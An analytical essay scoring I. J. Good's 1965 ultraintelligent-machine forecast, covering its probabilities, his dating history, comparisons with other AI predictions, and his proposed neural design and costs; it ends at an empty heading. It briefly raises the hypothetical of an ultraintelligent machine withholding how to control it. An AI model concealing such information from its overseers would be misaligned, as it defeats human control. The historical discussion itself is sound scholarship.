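# I. J. Good's 1965 forecast of an ultraintelligent machine, scored sixty years on

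## What Good's 1965 paper forecast

In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good published a forecast of an "ultraintelligent machine", one that would outdo people at every kind of thinking. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one before the twentieth century ended. The machine would then design better machines, setting off what Good named an "intelligence explosion", and people would have no need to invent anything else. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, credits Good's article with the basic argument that machines could create more intelligent machines, generation after generation.

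Irving John Good (1916–2009) grew up in London in a Polish Jewish family, took his doctorate in mathematics at Cambridge in 1941 and then joined Bletchley Park, the British wartime codebreaking centre. According to *A Conversation with I. J. Good* (Banks, 1996), he was the main statistician in teams led by Alan Turing and later by the chess champion Hugh Alexander and the mathematician Max Newman. The codebreakers used early electronic computers and Bayesian statistics, which treats a probability as a degree of belief and revises it as evidence arrives. Good remained a Bayesian all his life, so when he called something "more probable than not" he was stating a degree of belief. After the war he worked on computers with Newman and Turing at Manchester, then spent eleven years mostly in British signals intelligence. When the 1965 paper came out he held posts at Trinity College, Oxford, and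 the Atlas Computer Laboratory. He moved to Virginia Tech in 1967 and advised Stanley Kubrick on supercomputers for the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

### The paper

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) is based on talks Good gave at a conference on biocommunications in Los Angeles in October 1962 and at a meeting of the IEEE, the electrical engineers' professional body, in January 1963. He finished a first draft in April 1963 and a slightly amended version in May 1964, so the forecast is a year or two older than its usual date. It appeared in the sixth volume of the book series *Advances in Computers*, on pages 31 to 88, between a survey of information retrieval and one of digital training devices (dblp bibliography database, *Advances in Computers, Volume 6*, 1965).

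For the intelligence explosion, Good cited three earlier works of his own: a 1951 book review, a 1959 IBM research report on perceptrons (early artificial neural networks that learned to recognise simple patterns), and an essay in a collection he co-edited. The essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962), had already given a short version of the argument, in which people build a machine with the latent intelligence of a baby Newton or better, educate it, teach it how it is made, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, the filmmaker James Barrat traces the 1965 paper to Good's interest in neural networks, and particularly to a request from IBM that he evaluate the perceptron. Barrat dates the request to 1960, which is hard to reconcile with the 1959 report.

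Very little of the paper is forecast. Most of its 58 pages concern how the brain recalls things and stores meaning, and how one might estimate the probability of events that have never happened. The longest section, about twenty pages, develops a "subassembly theory", Good's modification of the psychologist Donald Hebb's proposal that groups of neurons which become active together are the physical basis of thought. Good offered no blueprint for building the machine. The forecast is in a four-page section near the front and in the first paragraph of the conclusions, which he described as "primarily the opinions of the writer".

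Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better ones, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

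The paper's conclusions add a date. Good judged it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine "within the twentieth century" and that people would need no further inventions after it, because it would set off an intelligence explosion. Later writers often join this passage to the earlier one. Vernor Vinge's *Technological Singularity*, an essay that did much to popularise the idea, prints the two as a single quotation with an ellipsis between them. Readers can easily miss that the probability appears in the conclusions and the proviso in the earlier passage.

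### Six claims

Those few sentences contain at least six claims, and they do not stand or fall together.

| Claim | What Good asserted | When it applies | What would count for it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Someone builds the machine before 2001 (probability above one half) | Unconditionally | A machine that meets the definition, running by 31 December 2000 | No such machine by then |
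| Kind of machine | Highly parallel, and probably a very large artificial neural network | To the first ultraintelligent machine | The first one works this way | The first one works some other way |
| Generality | The machine far surpasses the cleverest people at all intellectual activities | To any candidate, by definition | A wide lead over the best specialists in every field | One intellectual activity in which somebody keeps up |
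| Recursion | It designs better machines, and ability grows explosively | Once the machine exists | Machine-led design, then progress of unprecedented speed | Machine-led design, then progress at the old pace |
| Last invention | People need invent nothing more | Once the machine exists and the control condition holds | Machines supply every invention people need | A needed invention that only people can make |
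| Control condition | None: Good stated a requirement | Once the machine exists | The machine explains how to control it, and the method works | The machine withholds the method, or the method fails |

The date is the only unconditional forecast, and the deadline passed without anyone building the machine. The claims about recursion and the last invention describe what would follow if the machine existed, so the missed date neither refutes nor supports them. The claim about the kind of machine is also conditional, strictly speaking, but it is already possible to ask whether the most capable systems so far resemble the one Good described.

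Generality differs from the other items on the list because it is part of the definition, and a definition cannot turn out false. It becomes a forecast only when combined with Good's date. The definition is very demanding, since the machine must far surpass the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Good did not quantify "far", so people could disagree about whether a machine that beat every specialist by a little would qualify. He seems not to have worried much about the gap between ordinary ability and ultraintelligence. The computing pioneer B. V. Bowden had remarked on television that there was no point in building a machine with a man's intelligence, since it was easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good answered that if anyone could build such a machine, then at double the cost it could "fairly probably" be made ultraintelligent.

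In the 1962 essay, Good had also described what the world would look like if he was wrong about generality. People might have to settle for machines that were "merely fantastically useful" for retrieving information and for other work that needs a little intelligence and an immense memory. These machines would transform research and trade. They would translate languages and write music and poetry at great speed, but most of the results would seem uninspired by the standards of gifted people. He called this possibility a "ceiling" on machine intelligence and thought it "odds on" that no ceiling exists. His description shows that he would not have counted great commercial and scientific usefulness as fulfilling the forecast.

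Good's 1965 paper doesn't specify how fast growth must be to count as an explosion. In a note to his 1962 essay, he defined "explosive" as "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science". He was describing the development of science there, not intelligence, but the standard carries over well enough. Steady improvement would not meet it, nor would rapid improvement of a kind already seen in another field. Either a single machine that keeps improving itself or a line of successors would satisfy the claim, because Good allowed for both.

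It is also unclear when the recursion claim starts to apply. In 1965 the trigger is a machine that surpasses everyone at everything. In 1962 it was a machine with the gifts of a great scientist, and in the 1959 report it was a machine good enough to be put to work on designing a better one. A system that is superb at designing machines but poor at other things does not meet the 1965 definition, so it cannot decisively test the claim on that wording, but it might already be enough on the earlier ones. A fair test has to consider both the 1965 and earlier wordings, because nothing in the mechanism seems to require that the designer also be unsurpassed at unrelated tasks such as writing poetry.

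The last invention is easy to misread. Good wrote that people *need* make no further invention, and he did not predict that they would stop. Hobbyists and professionals could go on inventing for a thousand years without embarrassing him. What would embarrass him is a problem that people wanted solved, that the machines could not solve, and that human inventors could. An editorial note printed at the end of the 1962 essay suggests where to look: in some very difficult fields, human scientists might get the right sort of clue from experiences that nobody can translate into machine language. (The editor's example was psychical research, which has not aged well, but the general point does not depend on it.)

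The control condition is the only item in the table that Good did not predict. He stated it as a requirement for the last invention, and in that passage gave no opinion on how likely it was to be met. Elsewhere in the same section he took an economist's estimate that John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least 100,000 million pounds to the world, and valued the machine at a "megakeynes", a million times as much, or about 10<sup>17</sup> pounds. He added that "the sign is uncertain", because he was unsure whether the machine would be a good thing.

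Barrat points out that people who quote the famous passage almost always leave out the control condition and the paper's opening sentence, "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine." That sentence is arguably a seventh claim, and a much harder one to score, since only a human extinction that such a machine could have prevented would confirm it. In a 1998 biographical note, which Barrat found among papers that Good's assistant had kept, Good wrote that he now suspected "survival" should read "extinction".

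### One probability for two events

The concluding sentence has a feature that is easy to pass over, which is that Good put a single probability on two things at once. Write B for the event that someone builds an ultraintelligent machine before 2001, and L for the event that this machine is the last invention people need make. Good's statement is then

P(B and L) > 0.5

The probability that two things both happen can never be higher than the probability of either one. So P(B) must also be above 0.5, and so must P(L). The joint probability also splits into a product:

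P(B and L) = P(B) × P(L given B)

The second factor is the chance that the machine is the last invention, supposing that it exists. Since P(B) is at most 1, this factor too must be more than 0.5. If Good was equally confident about both factors, each had to exceed the square root of 0.5, about 0.71. A higher value for one factor allows a lower value for the other. Someone who gave the last invention a 60% chance, supposing the machine exists, would need to be more than 83% sure that the machine would be built by 2000. With 90% for the last invention, a little under 56% for the machine would be enough.

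Reading the sentence as "better than even odds of an ultraintelligent machine by 2000" therefore understates it. Unless Good was nearly certain of everything that came after, he was committed to a higher probability than that for the machine by 2000. On a looser reading, which the grammar just about permits, "more probable than not" applies separately to the machine and to what follows if it exists. Each probability then has to exceed 0.5, and their product need only exceed 0.25. But the joint reading, in which the phrase covers both claims together, seems fairer because Good studied probability professionally and the sentence contains only one probability.

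Good left the proviso about docility out of his concluding sentence. If he meant it to apply there too, then on the joint reading L can happen only if the machine is docile enough, so the probability that the machine is docile, given that one exists, must be at least P(L given B), which is above one half. Good would then have implicitly given control better than even odds, in a paper that calls the sign of the machine's value uncertain. Those positions are compatible, but such odds are more hopeful than the proviso alone suggests. Alternatively, he may have taken docility for granted in his conclusions, in which case we can't infer from the sentence how likely he thought it was.

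The higher the probability Good had in mind, the worse the missed date reflects on him. One common way to score a probability forecast is to square the difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gave the machine a 50% chance by 2000, as someone with no knowledge either way would, scores 0.25. A 71% forecast scores about 0.5, and a 90% forecast scores 0.81.

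## The dates Good gave between 1959 and 1970

The 1965 deadline was the third of four dates that Good published in eleven years, and the loosest. He gave the first in a December 1958 lecture at an IBM laboratory, which IBM printed the following June as *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959). The second is a guess near the end of his 1962 essay. The fourth is in *Some future social repercussions of computers* (Good, 1970), which sorted computers into thirteen generations, five of them still to come. Its abstract predicted the machine "within a few decades". Muehlhauser (2016), an analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy Project, checked the original sources for many early AI predictions and quotes a more exact figure from page 69 of the 1970 paper.

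| Year | What Good was dating | His wording | Dates implied | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1959 | "a really useful artificial brain" | "20 years multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", if it comes within 100 years | 1972 to 1989 | 20 |
| 1962 | A machine with a great scientist's gifts, and the explosive growth of science after it | "my guess of when all this will come to pass is 1978" | 1978 | 16 |
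| 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine that is also the last invention | "more probable than not that, within the twentieth century" | By the end of 2000 | Up to 36 |
| 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine | "c. 1994 ± 10", as Muehlhauser quotes it | 1984 to 2004 | 24 |

Good's 1959 estimate of twenty years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, gives a range of a little over 13 to 30 years, or 1972 to 1989 counting from the printed report. The range extends further on the late side than the early side, which suits a waiting time, since it can run on for decades but cannot fall below zero. Good did not state how likely the machine was to arrive within the range. His estimate also assumed that somebody would build the machine within a hundred years, which he called "odds on", a betting term for a probability above one half.

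Good's 1959 forecast was for a useful artificial brain, not an ultraintelligent one, but he expected little time between the two. He thought a mechanical brain would probably not be really useful until it was near a "critical size", and that the world would then go very quickly from having no very good machine to having a great many exceedingly good ones.

Good's reasons for the date were weak. He counted the enormous number of neurons in the human cortex against an early arrival. In its favour, he cited the speed of electronic components, which he thought might be a million times faster than neurons within ten years, and the wastefulness of natural evolution, which intelligent designers could avoid. He also cited the limited success programmers had already had in simulating intelligence on ordinary computers. These are reasons to think the project feasible, but they do not support an estimate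 of twenty years over one of forty.

### How the dates moved

The 1978 guess falls twenty years after the 1958 lecture, so Good seems to have kept his central estimate and dropped the range, though he did give a range for the machine's cost. He introduced the date with "For what it is worth" and immediately added that his expectations might be wrong.

Good had probably given up on 1978 by the time he finished the 1965 paper, which includes a later date that people rarely quote. He expected the best intellectual feats to come for a while from people and computers working very closely together, and he thought that what they achieved "by say 1980" would encourage large grants for further development. Those grants would have come too late for a machine finished in 1978.

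The famous sentence doesn't show this shift, because it gives only a latest date by which the machine would more likely than not exist. It fits a central date of either 1978 or 1994. When Good next named a year, in 1970, it was 1994. His central date had moved sixteen years later in only eight years. His range now extended to 2004, so he also allowed some chance that the machine would not be built in the twentieth century.

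### Scoring the 1965 sentence

Good's joint claim was wrong, and its Brier score (the squared error of the forecast) is just over 0.25. That is barely worse than the score for a 50% forecast, and a single score of that size is very little evidence about the forecaster.

Bayes' rule, Good's own preferred tool, can measure how little a single miss shows about a forecaster. Suppose two forecasters each give events a 51% chance. One is well calibrated, so the events happen 51% of the time. The other is overconfident, and they happen only 20% of the time. The first misses 49% of the time and the second 80%, so a miss is about 1.6 times as likely to come from the second. A reader who thought Good equally likely to be either kind of forecaster should, after a miss, put the probability that he was overconfident at about 62%. If Good's forecast for the machine alone was 71%, and the overconfident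 forecaster's events still happen 20% of the time, the ratio rises to about 2.8 and the probability to about 73%. This is some evidence against Good, but it is not conclusive.

It also matters how long a bet at even odds can stay open. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that the machine had the same chance of arriving in every year from 1965 on, and that these chances added up to 50% by the end of 2000. Good proposed no such model. If h is the yearly chance, then

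(1 − h)<sup>36</sup> = 0.5

which makes h about 1.9%. Over the 62 years to the end of 2026, the chance of the machine having arrived comes to

1 − (1 − h)<sup>62</sup> ≈ 0.70

A person who held this view in 1965 would have put the chance of no machine by the end of 2026 at about 30%, so that outcome would not be surprising.

The illustration favours Good, because he expected better components and more funding, which should make the yearly chance rise. If it rises in proportion to the time since 1965, and still adds up to 50% by the end of 2000, the figure for the end of 2026 is about 87%. That leaves a one-in-eight chance of no machine by then, so even that outcome would not be a disaster for a forecaster.

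### Why the narrower dates count against him more

The 1965 sentence allowed an almost 50% chance that nobody would build the machine in time. The 1970 estimate, as Muehlhauser quotes it, allowed a much smaller chance. Good did not explain what "± 10" meant, so any calculation needs an assumption. If he meant a bell curve with about a two-thirds chance of the machine arriving between 1984 and 2004, the chance of no machine by the end of 2026 was under one in a thousand. If he meant only an even chance of arrival in that range, it was about one in seventy. Both figures are much lower than the 30% or 13% that the 1965 sentence allows on the two illustrations above.

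The 1959 forecast is not as bad as it first looks, because it was conditional on an artificial brain coming within a century. If the factor of one and a half is again read as a two-thirds range, this time on a logarithmic scale, then the chance of the brain coming after 2000, given that it comes within a century, is only about 4%. But Good said only that its coming within a century was "odds on". If he meant 60%, his overall probability for an artificial brain by 2000 was about 58%, which is close to what he wrote in 1965.

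Despite the hedge, the range can no longer turn out to be right. If someone builds the artificial brain before 2059, it will have arrived decades after 1989, the end of the range. If nobody does, the condition fails and the forecast is neither right nor wrong. If today's language models already count as really useful artificial brains, the range was too early by more than thirty years.

Good gave no probability with his 1962 guess, so the Brier score does not apply to it. He expected to wait sixteen years, and by late 2026 the wait for a machine that meets his 1965 definition had lasted four times as long. The wait since his 1970 estimate had lasted about 2.4 times as long as he expected.

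All the misses are in the same direction, which is more informative than any single miss. The forecasts aren't independent, though, because Good made them all with the same picture of the problem. The 1962 date also looks like the 1959 date restated as a calendar year, so it would be fairer to count two forecasts than three.

The narrowness of Good's ranges is harder to excuse. In 1959 he allowed about ten years on the late side of his central date. By 1970 he had moved that date about fifteen years later, yet he again allowed ten years on the late side, even though the revision showed that he could be wrong by more than that.

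### Good among other early forecasters

Good gave all four of his dates between 1956 and 1973, the period Muehlhauser identifies as the peak of enthusiasm about AI. Two founders of the field also made optimistic forecasts in those years. Herbert Simon said in 1957 that machines would handle the same range of problems as the human mind "in a visible future", and that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. Marvin Minsky wrote in 1967 that people would substantially solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence "within a generation".

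Muehlhauser also found that later writers exaggerate some of the best-known examples. Simon predicted in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, but in the same passage he expected people to keep an economic advantage in many jobs. Minsky denied having told *Life* magazine in 1970 that a machine with average human intelligence was three to eight years away. Good's statements don't need this kind of correction, because he wrote them himself and gave years. In context, he appears to be one of the more optimistic people of the period.

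Some of his contemporaries were much more cautious. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came. At a 1961 panel, Minsky bet that a computer of the day, properly programmed, could eventually read handwriting faster than a person. John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs who said he was no computer expert, asked in reply how long he would have to wait. Good had access to the same information as Shannon and Pierce.

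*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) provides a larger comparison. It uses a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, which two researchers compiled by searching the literature. Of these, 95 gave a date for AI of roughly human ability. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, using the midpoint if the predictor gave a range and the 50% year if the predictor gave one. He classed 62 of the predictions as coming from experts and 33 from journalists, writers and amateurs.

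The dates varied widely, and experts often disagreed by fifty years. One cluster stood out, with 21 of the 62 experts (34%) and 13 of the 33 non-experts (39%) putting AI 16 to 25 years after the time of writing. Armstrong and Sotala saw no difference between the two groups and suspected that both had used similar psychological shortcuts. They blamed the task itself, because nobody learns for decades whether a prediction was right. They also listed Good's 1962 date among the predictions that rested only on the predictor's feelings.

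Good's three central dates fit the cluster, at 20, 16 and 24 years ahead. The 1965 sentence is one of the awkward cases that Armstrong had to decide by judgement, because "within the century" could be an end date or a range. The end date would be 35 years ahead, and the midpoint of the range would be 1982, 17 years ahead.

The same data gave little support to another popular theory, that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death. Good's forecast didn't fit the theory either. He died in 2009, five years after the last year in his 1970 range.

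The predictions do cluster, but the cluster supports only limited conclusions. Armstrong and Sotala themselves called the peak among experts weak evidence. They also found that 15 predictions whose dates had passed looked much like the whole collection, and concluded that recent predictions probably had the same faults. *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions*, from the research project AI Impacts, disputes that conclusion because short-range predictions have had more chance to fail. Suppose that for thirty years people divide their guesses evenly between ten, twenty and thirty years ahead. By the end, most of the ten-year guesses have failed and hardly any of the thirty-year ones have had time to, so the failures contain too many short guesses. If the failures nevertheless look like the whole collection, recent predictors must be guessing differently from earlier ones,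 so the resemblance cannot show that they repeat the old mistakes.

### Early optimists and the people who kept quiet

AI Impacts later cleaned the data, cutting the 95 predictions to 65, as its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes. It removed duplicates, survey results listed as if they were one person's predictions, and statements that were not about general AI. It also removed predictions that the same person had made less than ten years apart, which would leave at most two of Good's four. For each remaining prediction, it worked out the first year in which the predictor seemed to think AI more likely than not.

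Predictions from before and after 2000 had much the same distribution of waiting times, differing by at most about 15 percentage points at any length of wait. But all six predictions made before 1980 put AI sooner than the median wait of 30 years. If each had an even chance of falling on either side of the median, all six would fall on the early side only 1.6% of the time. Good's central dates also fell on the early side, so his optimism was typical of the people who published dates when he did.

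Published dates are a poor sample of what people believed, however. The best evidence is a 1972 survey of sixty-seven British and American computer scientists in or near the field of machine intelligence. Donald Michie, who worked in the field at Edinburgh, reported it in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (*Nature*, 1973). As Muehlhauser gives the results, 27% expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50 years. Nearly three-quarters therefore expected them after 1992.

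Good's "c. 1994" puts him just beyond the most optimistic group. His 1965 deadline, the end of 2000, is harder to place because it fell 28 years after the survey, between two of the options. Somewhere between 27% and 59% of the respondents could have agreed that human-level AI would come by then. Good's claim was more ambitious because he was predicting a machine that far surpasses every human, though he thought the extra step would be cheap.

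Nobody seems to have asked the survey's respondents how confident they were. AI Impacts' *Michie and overoptimism* points out that the choices were also coarse, so someone who expected a wait of 35 years might have rounded up to fifty. The median answer was fifty years, or 2022. AI Impacts compared this with ten surveys that others had run since 2005 and found it the third most distant of the eleven medians, where twenty to forty years is usual. On this evidence, the computer scientists of 1972 were no more hopeful than their successors. The survey is also a better guide to opinion in the field at the time than the early public predictions in the dataset, because it had about ten times as many respondents as there are predictions.

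People with something exciting to announce are more likely to publish a date. AI Impacts tested this by comparing seven surveys with the public statements of similar groups. About half of the surveys gave dates around a decade later than the statements did. The comparison is rough, and one survey of researchers in artificial general intelligence gave a date two years earlier than the matching statements. Muehlhauser makes a similar point about the 1950s and 1960s. Most early papers in the field gave no dates, and he suggests that sceptics may have had less reason to write any down. He found few sceptical forecasts from AI scientists of the period, and Shannon's was the clearest.

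Good's dates were ordinary among published forecasts but optimistic compared with the field as a whole, so far as one survey can represent it, although a sizeable minority shared his view. His credentials don't help in deciding whether that optimism was reasonable. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, compared the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, written by leading researchers in the new field, with the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's criticism of AI in the 1960s. They concluded that the researchers should have been more reliable by every reasonable measure available at the time, but that Dreyfus turned out to be right.

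Later predictors still expected human-level AI, but at later dates. In the AI Impacts dataset, the median year by which predictors thought it more likely than not is 2037. Among predictions made since 2000, the median is 2033 for people working specifically on general AI and 2051 for other AI researchers. As of late 2026, all of these years are still ahead, and all fall before 2059, the end of the century that Good allowed in 1959. However, the dataset already held 65 predictions when Muehlhauser sorted it in 2016, so it mostly or entirely predates the language models of the 2020s. If any of these years proves right for an artificial brain, Good's "odds on" will have been sound, but his twenty-year estimate will have been too early by more than half a century.

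## The machine Good expected to be built

Good gave little reasoning for his dates, but in 1965 he described the machine in some detail. It would consist largely of an artificial neural network, a web of simple units that learns as the connections between them strengthen or weaken. An ordinary computer would handle anything that people can reduce to formal steps, and the machine could also draw on a large, slow store of documents. It would handle everyday language easily, so a human instructor could teach it quickly and it could later teach the instructor. Its education would resemble a child's, with positive and negative reinforcement, and would go better if the machine had senses and artificial limbs.

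Much of this is now true of systems that do not meet his definition. The most capable AI systems of late 2026 are very large neural networks. People instruct them in ordinary language, and many can run programs and search documents. Developers first train a network to predict the next word in an enormous quantity of text, then use reinforcement with rewards to shape how it behaves.

Good expected most of the struggle to lie in building a machine with the intelligence of an ape, because he thought a baby's first familiarity with objects and sounds was more remarkable than anything it learns later. Language models instead learned to write essays and computer programs from text, without first passing through an ape-like stage.

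In a 1962 essay, Good predicted that people would be able to program computers in ordinary typed language if and only if nearly perfect machine translation became possible. Language models brought both, or something close to both, within a few years of each other. He also wrongly expected good translation to need a deep analysis of meaning, but neural networks learned to translate from examples.

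### Why it had to be ultraparallel

Good used "ultraparallel" to mean that a vast number of parts work at the same time, as neurons do. He expected large computers to reach a billion pulses a second by about 1980, and he thought electronics would probably be about a million times faster than the brain. But he put the number of neurons in the human cortex at about five billion, each with thousands of synapses, the junctions through which neurons signal to one another. One researcher had given him a figure of 300,000 synapses per neuron.

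Good did not do the calculation, but his figures imply that faster parts alone would not let a serial machine match the cortex. A machine that does one thing at a time, a million times faster than a neuron, can do the work of a million neurons, and the cortex has 5,000 times that many. If each neuron has a thousand synapses and every synapse counts as a separate piece of work, the machine falls short by a factor of five million. With 300,000 synapses per neuron, the factor is 1.5 billion.

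His other argument was based on memory. He estimated that a person learns at most ten million statements in a lifetime, and computers could already store that many. Finding the right statement was the hard part. A vocabulary of 30,000 words has 450 million possible pairs, and a serial machine would have to keep a long list of associations for every word and compare the lists one item at a time. Neurons conduct signals too slowly for the brain to search that way. Good also thought that the effort of recalling a word grows with the logarithm of its frequency rank. By that rule, the 1,000th most common word takes three times as much effort to recall as the tenth, whereas searching straight down a list would take 100 times as much.

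Good thought it "just possible" that the machine would not need ultraparallel working. Neurons are unreliable, so the brain probably uses much of its capacity for duplication, and a machine with reliable parts might need far fewer operations.

Good's forecast of computer speed was about twenty years early. The Cray-1, a leading supercomputer of 1976, ran at 80 million cycles a second, and commercial processors reached a billion only around 2000. Speeds have risen only a few times over since then, so engineers have had to get most of their gains by making more parts work at once. Parallelism therefore mattered even more than Good's numbers implied. A modern AI chip has thousands of arithmetic units, and companies connect tens of thousands of these chips to train a large model. Good guessed that a machine that could rival the brain would need millions of parallel units, and these clusters have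 at least tens of millions.

Good suggested connecting artificial neurons by giving each one a tiny radio transmitter and receiver. Two neurons would be connected if they were tuned to nearby frequencies, and learning would consist of better tuning. The idea was not adopted, and AI chips use wires and optical fibre instead.

### The subassembly theory

Good proposed his subassembly theory to explain how a network could remember and understand things. It starts from Hebb's cell assembly, a large group of neurons that can all fire within the same quarter or half second. The neurons excite one another, which keeps the assembly active for a moment, while it suppresses the rest of the cortex enough that no other assembly can dominate. An assembly often stands for a word or a familiar phrase, and only one holds a person's attention at a time.

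Good estimated its size by analogy with a filing system that uses punched cards. Suppose each word uses a random fraction f of the neurons, and a thought combines about twenty words or clues, the number in the game of twenty questions. The brain can form the greatest variety of patterns if a full combination uses about half the neurons, so

(1 − f)<sup>20</sup> = 0.5

which makes f about 0.034, or a thirtieth of the cortex for each word. Good said that this was not much better than a guess. The important part is the principle behind it, that many neurons share the storage of each memory and each neuron helps to store many memories.

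Good added the subassembly, a smaller and more tightly connected group within an assembly. When an assembly tires and breaks up, some of its subassemblies stay active for between a second and several minutes, typically about ten seconds. They are too weak to hold attention, but all those still active from earlier assemblies help determine which assembly fires next, along with sensory input and the assembly active at the time.

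He illustrated this with people who can recite hundreds of digits of pi. Each digit has one assembly, so the current digit alone cannot determine the next. But if no run of six digits repeats within the first 500, the last six digits always determine the next. For example, 5 follows 4, 1, 5, 9, 2, 6. Each assembly leaves behind several subassemblies that fade at different rates, so the mixture still active at any moment records which digits came before and in what order.

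As in Hebb's theory, long-term memory is stored in the strengths of synapses. Good proposed that these strengths change in random steps. A synapse that has just helped a neuron fire has a small probability of moving up a step, and one that has gone unused for a while has a small probability of moving down. If every use strengthened a synapse, all synapses would end up at full strength and the brain could no longer tell one memory from another.

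The theory also gives an account of meaning, as the difference that a statement makes to what the hearer thinks next. Write A for a possible next assembly, H for the assemblies that came before, G for the hearer's frame of mind and T for the statement. Good's first approximation to the meaning of T is the set of values, over every A, H and G, of

log [ P(A | H, G, told T) / P(A | H, G, told that T is false) ]

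Suppose that being told a pan is hot gives the thought "don't touch it" a probability of 0.8, and being told that it isn't hot gives 0.1. The ratio is 8, and its base-2 logarithm is 3. Negating the statement swaps the two probabilities, which changes 3 to −3, so the negation has the opposite meaning. Good rejected the more obvious comparison, with a hearer who has been told nothing, because the result would depend on what the hearer already believed. If the hearer already knew the pan was hot, being told so would barely change the probability, and the statement would seem to mean almost nothing.

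Good thought that brains store meanings because it saves space. If people can express every proposition in a hundred ways, a brain that stored the wording would need a hundred entries for each proposition and 10,000 links for each pair of associated propositions, while a brain that stored the meaning would need one of each. He admitted that the number 100 was a pure guess.

### Whether the designers needed to understand the brain

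In the abstract of his 1965 paper, Good wrote that to design the machine, "we need to understand more about the human brain or human thought or both". He even suggested an experimental network with the proportions of the human cortex, 50 units thick and 10,000 by 10,000 across, because he thought the cortex was unlikely to have evolved to be so thin for no reason.

Today's leading systems are loosely inspired by the brain, but the people who built them did not work from the subassembly theory or any other worked-out theory of how it thinks. Early researchers modelled the artificial neuron on the real one, and some later designs borrowed from what biologists had learned about vision. After that, progress came mostly from trying network designs, measuring which learned best and making those bigger.

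These networks also learn differently from the one Good described. His synapses change only in response to what happens at the synapse and to reinforcement. Modern training uses backpropagation, which calculates how a small change in each connection would alter the error in the final answer, and then adjusts all the connections together. Most neuroscientists doubt that the brain does this directly.

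Good can be defended on two grounds. Nobody has yet built a machine that meets his definition, so doing so may still require a better understanding of the brain. He also hedged in the paper. He thought the designers might not need a detailed theory of meaning, because a network with well-chosen settings would learn meaning much as a child does. He added that designers could substitute "money and complication" for ingenuity. A well-designed machine of a billion components might be capable of ultraintelligence with the right education, but a carelessly designed one with ten thousand times as many might do equally well. AI companies have mostly taken the second option, so this hedge describes what happened better than the abstract does.

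Some of Good's ideas about language did later appear in working systems, although researchers seem to have developed them independently. Good noticed that people connect "ferry" with "fare" even if they have never encountered the two words together, because they connect "bus" with "fare" and group ferries with buses. He concluded that a machine should link words that appear in similar contexts, as well as words that occur together.

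In his section on document retrieval, Good proposed giving every index term and every document a list of numbers, which a computer would derive from how often each term occurs in each document. The match between a term's list and a document's list would show how relevant the document was to the term. He judged the calculation "exceedingly great" for the computers of his time. Latent semantic analysis, published in 1990, is a very similar method, and today's language models also represent words as long lists of numbers.

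He also considered a good short-term memory essential to intelligence. He estimated the brain's at about twenty assemblies, or ten seconds, and thought a machine might do better with a somewhat longer span, up to some limit. Current language models can take in hundreds of thousands of words at once. He was right about the need but greatly underestimated how far designers could extend the span.

### What the machine would cost

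In 1962 Good based his estimate of the cost on the size of the brain. He took the cortex to have ten billion neurons (twice his later figure), each with perhaps a hundred dendrites, the branches through which a neuron receives signals. That makes a trillion branches to imitate. Muehlhauser transcribes the resulting price as 10<sup>8.7 ± 1.0</sup> dollars, or about $500 million, with a range of about $50 million to $5 billion.

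Good did not show how he got from neurons to dollars. His central figure works out to five cents per neuron, in a year when a single transistor cost many times that. He still suspected his estimate was too high, because electronic parts would run about a million times as fast as neurons. Presumably he thought one fast part could do the work of many slow ones in turn.

In 1965 Good supposed that with $100 billion it might be possible to simulate every neuron of "a whole man" at ten dollars each, 200 times the price per neuron implied by his earlier estimate. He thought the most anyone was likely to provide was a "millikeynes", a thousandth of Keynes's estimated worth to the world, or £100 million ($280 million at the exchange rate of the time). He doubted that anyone would provide even this unless the machine had already been built.

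Good valued the machine at a megakeynes, a billion times this budget of a millikeynes, so the spending is worth it if it has better than one chance in a billion of producing the machine. But the argument would justify almost any expense, and it works only if the machine is a benefit. Good was unsure that it would be, and if harm on the same scale is just as likely, the expected gain disappears.

American consumer prices are now about eleven times what they were in the early 1960s. The table converts Good's figures on that basis.

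| Year | What the money would pay for | Good's figure | In 2026 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1959 | A machine good enough to start designing better ones | $100 million | $1.1 billion |
| 1962 | A machine with a great scientist's gifts | $500 million ($50 million to $5 billion) | $5.5 billion ($550 million to $55 billion) |
| 1965 | The largest budget he thought likely | About $280 million | $3 billion |
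| 1965 | Simulating every neuron of a whole man | $100 billion | $1.1 trillion |

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in 2023 that training GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million, which is below Good's 1962 range. In 2024 Dario Amodei, who runs its rival Anthropic, said that some models then in training were costing about $1 billion, which is within the range. Spending on buildings and equipment is far higher. In January 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced a plan to invest $500 billion in American data centres over four years. That is nine times the top of Good's range, although data centres also serve customers and many different models.

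Good's cost estimate can't be judged yet, because nobody has built the machine. It was a good guess at the cost of a single serious attempt. It might have seemed wild in 1962, when it was nearly 0.1% of the annual output of the United States. The same share of today's economy would be about $25 billion.

### How far short the computers fell

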